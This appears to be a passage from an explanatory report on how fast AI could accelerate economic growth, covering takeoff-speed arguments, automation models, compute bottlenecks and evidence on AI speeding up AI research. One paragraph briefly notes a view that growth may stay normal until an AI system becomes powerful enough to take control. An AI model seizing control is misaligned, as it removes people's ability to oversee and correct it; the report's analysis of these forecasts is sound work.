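Most forecasters consider growth of 4 to 5 percent high. In a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises, only AI industry specialists expected growth above 4 percent a year, even assuming rapid AI progress. Moll has bet on his view with the philosopher William MacAskill. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll pays $40,000 if US income per person exceeds its previous peak by at least 15 percent within a year at any time before 2034. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. The odds imply a 20 percent chance of such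 growth. Moll would win even if growth reached 9 percent, about twice his baseline.

Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy. The same criticism applies to economists who extrapolate from electricity to AI. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their views on AI.

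### Could AI shorten the delay?

One reply is that AI could do the reorganising itself. Engineers needed decades to learn to design factories around small motors, whereas an AI system might redesign an office's workflow and rewrite its old software within weeks. IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* reports that Levie, head of the software company Box, estimates that teams which rebuild their processes around AI agents can increase output up to tenfold in some jobs. He offers no measurements, and his company sells software to such teams.

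Even if he is right, thinking accounts for only part of the delay. A change might take ten years: four to design it and write the software, two to train people, and four to obtain approvals and wait for old contracts to expire. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the change still takes 6.4 years. If training speeds up equally, it takes 4.6 years. A speedup of that size would shorten forecasts from decades to years in lightly regulated office work, but it would help much less in hospitals or power grids.

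New firms could also bypass the old ones, as some new factories did during electrification. *The pause before the gale* describes a common expectation that productivity will rise mainly in the minority of firms willing to rethink how they work. The speed of the transition then depends on how fast those firms take over the market. If AI-based firms produce 1 percent of output and their output doubles every year relative to everyone else's, they will produce half of all output in under seven years. If their relative output grows by 30 percent a year instead, it will take 17 or 18 years.

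OnlyCFO's *New ICONIQ Benchmarks* reports that the best AI start-ups now reach $100 million in annual revenue in a matter of quarters. But the investment firm ICONIQ picked the sample by hand, mostly from companies it had funded. A company of that size also makes up only about three millionths of a $30 trillion economy, and it may find banking or medicine harder to enter than software.

The most persuasive reply is that cognitive work needs little new physical equipment. Electrification required new buildings and wiring, while office workers can use AI on the computers they already have. This is a strong reason to expect AI to spread faster than electric motors did.

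Jones and Tonetti's figures, discussed earlier, imply that free cognitive work would raise output by between 19 and 78 percent, depending on how well the people it replaces can move to other jobs. If the whole gain arrived within ten years, on top of the usual 2 percent annual growth, the economy would grow by an average of roughly 4 to 8 percent a year. Spread over 15 years, the average would be 3 to 6 percent, a range that includes Moll and Imas's baseline. Their baseline therefore doesn't require AI to spread as slowly as electricity did. Faster growth would probably require machines that also do physical work, which people would have to build, install and pay for, as they did with electric motors.

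## A large acceleration spread over years

Weak links and slow adoption delay growth, but they don't necessarily keep it low. Several forecasters expect output to grow five or ten times as fast as it does today, but doubt that one company's software will cause this within months. They think AI will take over one kind of work after another in many industries, and that everyone will notice long before growth peaks.

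### Weaker systems arrive first

The best-known version of this view comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, someone will build a very capable AI system before anyone builds an incredibly capable one. If the best system could make world output grow by 100 percent a year, a slightly worse one might manage 50 percent, and Christiano expects the worse one to arrive years, not months, earlier. Weaker systems would therefore have already transformed the world by the time the most capable one arrived.

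Christiano calls this a slow takeoff. His proposed test is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 percent a year, while doubling in one year requires 100 percent. If annual growth went through 3, 10, 30 and 60 percent before exceeding 100, the economy would pass because output would more than double in those four years, but it would fail if growth jumped straight from 3 percent to more than 100.

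AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares the test with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could be moderate by Bostrom's definition. AI Impacts also looked for historical precedents for the test, going back as far as the period between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, for which any estimate of world output is very rough.

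Christiano's argument assumes that a slightly worse system is almost as useful as the best one, which could be false if weak links limit output. In Jones and Tonetti's free-task formula, AI that does half of all tasks for free raises output by only 35 percent if σ is 0.3. If AI then went from half of all tasks to all of them within a year, output would jump with little warning. If σ is 0.5, automating the first half would double output, which would be a much clearer warning.

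In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson describes world growth as a series of phases, each with a steady growth rate. Output doubled roughly every quarter of a million years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years in farming societies and every 15 years in the industrial era. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 280 in the first transition and 60 in the second. A third transition of similar size would cut it to between three weeks and three months.

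Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from. Growth at that pace would be explosive by any definition, and Hanson differs from people who expect a sudden software explosion mainly on where it would come from. He thinks innovation consists mostly of small improvements that firms throughout the economy make and copy from one another, so no single project is likely to pull far ahead and the economy would speed up as a whole.

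### Automating ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett quantify this idea in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They argue that AI raises growth mainly by doing ordinary jobs, with research and development (R&D) playing a minor part throughout. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* describes the view they oppose as the narrative of an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one.

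Erdil and Barnett start with US output per hour, which grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public R&D contributed about the same, so R&D in total accounts for about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from more capital per worker, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

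A 1 percent increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6 percent, which Erdil and Barnett estimate is five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in R&D. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so if AI can do both research and ordinary work, most of the money is in ordinary work. Automating that work would enlarge the economy, allowing more investment and more learning by doing. Erdil and Barnett think growth could reach ten times today's rate or higher.

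The one-fifth figure probably understates research's contribution to growth. Firms buy more machines partly because better technology makes them worth buying, and this accounting attributes the resulting growth to capital. In a standard growth model with a labour share of 60 percent, each point of productivity growth eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7 points. Research would then account for about a third of the growth.

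A more serious weakness is that the record covers only periods when researchers were scarce. A permanent thousandfold increase in research effort would eventually raise technology tenfold, assuming Jones's β of 3 for the whole economy and no duplicated effort. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology used only to automate R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they dispute that this would be its most valuable use.

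They also expect AI to master ordinary jobs before it masters research. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would let AI do only six of the 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They reason that by the time AI can do all of these tasks, it will already have taken over many routine jobs. This argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for AI research, where the experiments run on computers.

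Erdil and Barnett call the result a "general automation explosion" and expect it to be widespread and highly visible. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expects transformative growth to take 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expects it in 10 to 15. In the interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject an intelligence explosion but predict an economy that doubles every year or two. They also co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the idea that the value lies in automating work broadly.

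### Investment, computing power and output

Epoch AI's GATE model turns broad automation into a simulation. Epoch AI describes its core as an automation feedback loop:

1. The economy invests in chips, data centres and research on better hardware and algorithms. Together these determine effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency.
2. Training with more effective compute increases the share of tasks AI can do. Running AI with more of it increases the number of digital workers available for each of those tasks.
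3. Digital workers, people and capital produce output.
4. Part of the extra output pays for more investment, and the process repeats.

This resembles the economic loop of Davidson and colleagues, in which higher output finances more research, but here most of the money can go into building and running machines. The loop slows because rapid construction costs more than gradual construction, tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest, and hardware eventually runs into physical limits. Users can also choose whether the people whose tasks AI takes over all move to the remaining tasks or stop working altogether.

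*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), Cunningham's longer table of predictions, lists growth of about 30 percent a year for GATE, with investment in computing that may exceed a tenth of world GDP. Full automation still takes decades. At that growth rate, output doubles in about two years and eight months and nearly triples in four years. An economy that reached this rate and stayed there would double within four years without ever doubling within one, so GATE's typical path is a gradual takeoff, though most people would find it astonishingly fast.

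The path depends on a level of investment nobody has attempted. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, compared with commitments of $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate data centre project. The figure is high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth a large part of that each year.

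Epoch AI takes the gap as a sign that the world may be investing far too little. But the result also depends heavily on the model's decision-maker, a planner who knows how AI will develop and values everyone's future consumption. Real investors don't know whether the next thousandfold increase in compute will automate half of all jobs or very few, and competitors may capture the gains. Optional parts of *GATE* account for uncertainty and for benefits that investors can't capture, and both should reduce investment. The 30 percent figure is better read as what might happen if society invested heavily in automation and the investment paid off.

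The model also omits some factors that would speed growth and others that would slow it. It ignores shortages of training data and treats algorithmic progress as a single number, which may make AI progress too smooth. It has no productivity growth from outside AI, and its list of tasks never changes. Epoch AI warns that the model is likely to predict poorly near and after full automation. In the model, training compute is valuable mainly because it automates more tasks, so spending on it drops to zero once every task is automated, even though better AI might still do things no person can.

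### From software to chip factories

GATE treats better algorithms, better chips and more chips as parts of one process. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, separate them into three feedback loops that start at different times:

- **Software.** AI improves algorithms, which improves AI. This loop will probably be automated first, and its main delay is the time it takes to train a new model.
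- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. New designs take longer to reach data centres than new software does.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chip factories and the equipment in them. This loop will probably come last, and building a factory takes longest.

Each additional feedback loop also raises the maximum possible gain. Suppose the best possible software could get 100 times as much out of existing chips, the best possible chips were 100 times better than today's, and the world could eventually make 100 times as many. Improving software alone would yield at most a 100-fold gain. Improving chip technology as well would raise the limit to 10,000-fold, and expanding chip production too would raise it to 1,000,000-fold.

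As in the network models above, an explosion is still possible if the software loop is weak, because better chips, or failing that more chip factories, could compensate. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, therefore distinguishes a software explosion, an "AI-technology" explosion and a "full-stack" explosion that needs all three loops.

The later loops are likely to be slower because their generation time, as Ord calls it, is longer. If each generation of chip factories takes three years to build and doubles capacity, capacity grows by 26 percent a year. If robots cut construction to one year, capacity doubles every year. Even then, people would have time to see construction sites, rising electricity demand and new supply chains. A full-stack explosion would also spread power across many countries and industries, while a software explosion would concentrate it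 in one country or company.

Whether the whole process is gradual therefore depends on its first stage. If software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration, the first jump could still come within months, and the later stages would start from a much higher level.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how different speeds of automation would affect the US economy by the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper. Anthropic develops the Claude models, so it has a stake in how important people think AI will be, though the authors write that the views are their own.

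The model sorts workers into two groups. About 62 percent have cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which AI can affect. Everyone else, from electricians to care assistants, does work that AI does not affect before 2030. When AI takes over cognitive tasks, some workers must find jobs in the other group, and unemployment rises because this takes time. AI also increases the demand for capital, because machines do work that people used to do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

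| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labour tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

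The extreme scenario assumes that within three and a half years, AI can help with or do about 80 percent of cognitive work, and firms use it in 60 percent of the cases where it could help. In those cases, it more than doubles productivity and does 90 percent of the work without a human. The scenario also assumes that no new tasks appear for the people AI replaces. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* reports that, according to Anthropic, this would probably require AI that improves itself as well as very rapid adoption.

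Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of labour tasks and that people used it in a tenth of those cases, which comes to 1.4 percent of all labour tasks. To reach 30 percent by 2030, that share has to multiply by 2.4 every year. It multiplies by 1.85 a year in the substantial scenario and by 1.35 in the modest one. The three paths hardly differ before 2028, so moderate growth up to late 2026 is consistent with all of them.

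The extreme scenario also needs a lot of new capital. Productivity gains account for less than half of the extra GDP, and most of the rest comes from a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. If investors are less willing to supply capital than assumed, GDP is only 21 percent higher. If they will supply as much as is needed at the usual return, GDP is 43 percent higher.

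The model can't produce an explosion, so its 15.4 percent growth is not an upper limit. The authors set the pace of AI improvement themselves. In the model, discoveries don't make AI better, and research speeds up only because a bigger economy spends more on it. With ideas getting harder to find at the usual rate, this extra spending raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, which the authors think is probably too low. They also leave out robots, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. Without robots, the surge would eventually fade as AI ran out of cognitive work to take over.

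Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers enter their own assumptions. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults for theirs. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, very close to the substantial scenario. Respondents disagreed widely, and about 30 percent expected AI to save no time, even on tasks suited to it. In the model, how widely firms use AI matters as much as what it can do. Korinek, who now works for Anthropic, points out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even the most impressive AI won't affect the economy if it goes unused.

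### Too fast for institutions

A gradual takeoff may still be too quick for governments and other institutions to handle. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with an economy split into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI can improve smoothly for years while its part is too small to matter, then dominate the whole economy almost at once.

Suppose AI produces 0.1 percent of output and that part grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent. Total growth is 3 percent in the first year, 11 percent in the second, 81 percent in the third and 438 percent in the fourth, although AI's own growth rate never changes. On annual figures, the economy passes Christiano's test, since by the end of the third year output has slightly more than doubled in four years. But only about two years separate the first unusual GDP figure from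 the complete transformation of the economy.

The Anthropic scenarios suggest what governments would have to do in so little time. In the extreme one, workers as a whole earn about what they would have without AI, and the entire gain in GDP goes to the owners of capital. Cognitive workers lose 31 percent of their combined earnings. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare together, would make up for that loss and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They add that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent.

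Anthropic's Jack Clark told NPR that such growth would give governments options that are "unimaginable today". Governments would have the money, but legislators would have to pass the programmes within two or three years, while unemployment was climbing towards 12 percent. Erdil and Barnett are more hopeful that society would have time to react. They expect several waves of job losses before growth becomes explosive, and think these would change public opinion about AI well in advance. This early change in opinion is an advantage over a sudden explosion, but it helps only if laws change faster than the economy does.

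### A laboratory that outruns the economy

Christiano assumes that companies sell their weaker systems widely while they build stronger ones. A leading laboratory might instead keep its best systems for its own research. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that for a year or two, AI companies will concentrate on skills that speed up AI research and neglect the rest. Automation would then reach AI researchers gradually but teachers and novelists more abruptly.

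A laboratory's lead over the public depends more on its rate of progress than on how long it keeps a system private. If its systems become three times as capable each year and it releases them after six months, its private systems are 1.7 times as capable as the public ones. If an internal software explosion raises the pace to threefold a month, the same delay makes them 729 times as capable. World output might barely have changed by then. Some people who expect a sudden explosion think growth will stay close to normal until an AI system is powerful enough to take control, in which case Christiano's four-year doubling would never happen.

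The main reason to doubt this is that each generation of AI has cost more to train than the last, and a company that sells nothing has to persuade investors to pay for years of private research. Erdil and Barnett expect laboratories to earn more from automating ordinary office work than from building specialised research systems. Competitors also put pressure on a company to release what it has. These pressures are strong as long as progress requires ever more chips, but they would be much weaker if a company could make most of its progress with the chips it already owned.

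## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A company can therefore make most of its progress on chips it already owns only if its researchers can replace experiments with thinking. Otherwise, a million automated researchers will soon be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

### Two inputs to research

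The CES function from the first section can describe this choice. Its output is research effort, and its two inputs are experimental compute C and research labour L (human or AI). Compute has weight γ. Suppose γ is 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and a company adds AI researchers but no chips. The table shows how much research effort rises.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
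| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | unlimited | unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power (σ) is 0.5, having a thousand times as many AI researchers only doubles research effort, and adding more has almost no further effect. If σ is 2, the same thousandfold increase raises research effort 266-fold.

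Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the software loop when AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. In terms of feedback strength, their results are:

- If σ is above one, E approaches 1 − β + λ, as if compute were no obstacle.
- If σ is exactly one, E is 1 − β + (1−γ)λ.
- If σ is below one, E falls towards 1 − β, its value for a fixed team of people.

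If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is 1.25, the value in GATE. With γ at two thirds, E is then 1.2, 0.53 or 0.2, so the same returns to research produce an explosion in one case and a slowdown in the other two. With σ below one, a lasting explosion would require ideas to get easier to find. If they did, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

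### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the choices of DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023), in each case up to 2024. They assume that each company does its research as cheaply as it can, so it shifts from people to compute when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of the shift reveals σ:

ln(C/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

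If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company then uses ten times as much per employee, σ is one. If it uses a hundred times as much, σ is two.

The data consist of 27 yearly observations. Headcounts come from the data provider PitchBook and include staff who do no research. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used. The figures for research compute are the least reliable, because Whitfill and Wu applied a single ratio to every company and year. That ratio came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

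The model was fitted in two versions. In the compute version, the raw amount of research compute matters, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which would mean that thought and compute can easily replace each other.

In the frontier version, useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so the relevant quantity is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. These experiments can become more expensive even as computation gets cheaper. If computation costs a tenth as much but the largest model needs a thousand times as much of it, each experiment costs a hundred times as much. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

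The estimates differ because compute's growing share of spending over the decade can be explained in two ways, depending on prices. If compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, the growing share suggests that companies were replacing people with it. If experiments were getting more expensive, it suggests that companies could not do without them.

| Test | Compute version | Frontier version |
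|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar. But the σ estimate of 0.89 is below one, though not significantly, so even the compute version does not reliably place σ in the explosive range above one.

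Both versions have a serious flaw. If raw compute were all that mattered, adding the size of frontier training runs to the equation should not change the estimate, but doing so changes the estimate completely. In the frontier version, the fixed ratio of one third keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, so the estimate depends only on changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu warn that it "could be badly wrong". In the September 2026 paper they wrote with Cunningham and others, they still call their findings inconclusive.

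### Where the research compute goes

The one-third ratio probably understates research compute. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost it spreads over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumes a two-year spread, which raises the research figure to $2 billion. It combines the two categories into $5 billion of research and development because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. It estimates that the final training runs of released models cost only about $500 million.

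The other 90 percent paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI therefore spent nine times as much on this other research as on final training, a ratio 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assume. Their estimates of σ would not change if their assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but they would if the true ratio changed over the decade.

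Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, find a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their costs before going public. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often.

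Heavy spending on experiments does not reveal σ, because a company would spend heavily on them whether they were indispensable or just a cheaper substitute for researchers. But even people who expect an explosion think experiments will keep using much of the compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments and only 5 to 10 percent to run its AI researchers.

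### Gains that appear only at large scale

Scarce compute could also limit what there is to discover. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that an earlier study found for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for the others brings the total to less than a factor of 100.

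Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, and the trend implies a factor of 352 at 2023 scale. The other change was a better rule, called Chinchilla scaling, for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text, which adds a factor of 3.7.

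Gundlach and colleagues can explain a 3,360-fold total gain this way, and the two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated the figure from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading models of 2023, and it is sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTMs. They did not test better data or the reasoning methods that came later.

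If they are right, a company with a fixed stock of chips cannot expect efficiency to keep improving at its past rate. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it further achieves nothing until more chips arrive.

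Small tests could also miss the best ideas. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and confirm.

As another explanation, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing, and that with a fixed stock they would look for methods that make better use of small training runs. University groups already do this to some extent, but no leading company has had to, so nobody knows how much there is to find.

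### Chips, power and money

The elasticity matters less while the supply of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If this continues, the total stock will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too, more slowly than the 3.3-fold rate mentioned earlier. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

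Electricity is one constraint on computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts by January 2026, about twice the consumption of New York City. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every 10 months. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

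Money may run short sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Industry-wide investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-up would require dramatic economic changes. If spending doubled every year from that level, it would reach $8 trillion after three years, more than a quarter of US output. Better chips can add some computing power without more spending, but the recent pace of growth probably cannot last many more years unless AI greatly increases output or revenue.

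### Data as a further limit

More thinking and more chips may also be of little use without better training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think better filtering of web text was probably a one-time gain, but that AI could help produce data for later stages of training, such as practice tasks that a computer can mark. Producing this data also takes compute, and in the AI 2027 forecast the leading company devotes 20 percent of its compute to synthetic data.

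The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that claims a tenfold efficiency gain from its own new dataset, although most older web datasets in the comparison were within a factor of three of one another. The study behind the 22,000-fold figure suggests that most new algorithms get more out of the same data, which would make data less of a limit.

### Replacing experiments with thought

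Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that compute would stop an explosion early on. Studies of other industries give values of σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would limit the speed-up to a maximum of between 2 and 100 times. He considers a maximum below 10 implausible, because an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could choose better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early. Studies of factories also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. He guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1.

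Davidson concludes that the bottleneck would hardly matter until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. That seems too optimistic even on his own assumptions. In the table above, σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 give similar results for a tenfold increase in labour but already differ by a factor of three for a thousandfold increase.

The cap also depends on how scarce labour is today. A commenter on Davidson's post points out that experimental compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012 and research labour by only three or four. If the two are hard to substitute, labour should now be the scarce input, and adding more of it should help greatly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that suggests otherwise, in which researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If companies divide their money sensibly, the free-task formula then caps the gain from unlimited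 labour at 1.5-fold for σ = 0.5 and 7.6-fold for σ = 0.83. The cap would be higher if companies wanted more good researchers than they could find.

Davidson's best argument builds on the point he made with Eth, that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If doubling efficiency doubles both the AI researchers and the experiments, research effort doubles regardless of σ, and E returns to 1 − β + λ. But the argument fails if experiments must stay close to frontier scale. If each useful test needs 1 percent of the compute of the largest training run, a company can run only 100 tests with the compute for that run, however efficient its algorithms are.

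Davidson replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, leaving room for fewer near-frontier experiments. This is good evidence that progress does not strictly require such experiments. It is weaker evidence that researchers' thinking replaced them, because total compute grew enormously over the same period and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from that growth.

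Small tests that predict results at large scale would also help. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size is reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many tests with the same computing power. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed gain does not change the condition for an explosion. To change it, the necessary tests would have to keep shrinking relative to the largest models.

The work of Gundlach and colleagues includes one case where extrapolating from small models succeeded and one where it failed. Their tiny models imply that the transformer was 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 scale, close to an earlier estimate of 60. However, the scaling rule that Chinchilla replaced was wrong partly because it was extrapolated from models that were too small. The two rules worked about equally well in the range tested for the older rule and diverged only at larger scale.

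### A trial that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling research labour would reveal little about σ. With equal weights, it raises research effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if σ is 2, and no manager could judge that difference. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise effort about twofold if σ is 0.5 and thirtyfold if it is 2. Only AI labour is cheap enough for a trial of that size, and researchers would also have to check whether the resulting improvements still work in large models.

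Companies could help without running a trial by publishing how much compute they use for research each year and how large their experiments are relative to their largest training runs. The first figure would replace the assumed one-third ratio. If the relative size of experiments kept falling while algorithms improved as fast as before, the compute version of Whitfill and Wu's model would be closer to the truth. If it stayed the same, automated researchers would probably have to wait for chips.

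## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

If AI is speeding up AI research, researchers should be getting more done and models should be improving faster. Until late 2026, most public evidence was about researchers' productivity, and much of it came from asking people how productive they felt. In November 2026, METR published figures on the pace of model improvement, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data.

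### How much faster developers work

IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. Each programmer listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, in a large open-source project they had contributed to for years. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

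The programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20 percent.

The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools were from early 2025. The gap between how fast people thought they worked and their measured speed matters more for the later evidence, since better models don't necessarily make people better at judging their own speed.

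METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but warned in February 2026 that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's effect (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and its measurements of working time were unreliable for some participants.

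The refusals probably make the measured benefit too small. Suppose AI makes half of developers three times as fast and does nothing for the rest. If everyone in the first group refuses to give it up, the trial will find no effect.

Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on self-assessment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's researchers reported a gain of about four times in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's document describing the model's abilities and risks. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high.

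In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Lines of code are easier to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this figure that if each line is worth as much as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output. He adds that others at METR disagree.

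If code counts as much in research as all other inputs combined, and output follows the simple production function with σ = 1, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 2.8, the square root of eight. But if AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, useful code has quadrupled and research output has doubled. If code counts for a third instead of half, the same fourfold increase in useful code multiplies research output by 1.6.

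AI companies also publish figures on how much research AI does. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, readers can't tell whether it rose from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent. In an Anthropic test of decisions that come up in AI research, Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

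According to Cunningham and colleagues, models now generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but still fail most complex debugging problems. So AI has become useful for more parts of research, though these results don't measure how much faster the whole process runs.

### A threshold of 15 percent

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback was strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Their condition, a rearrangement of the expression for feedback strength, is that the product of three quantities is above one.

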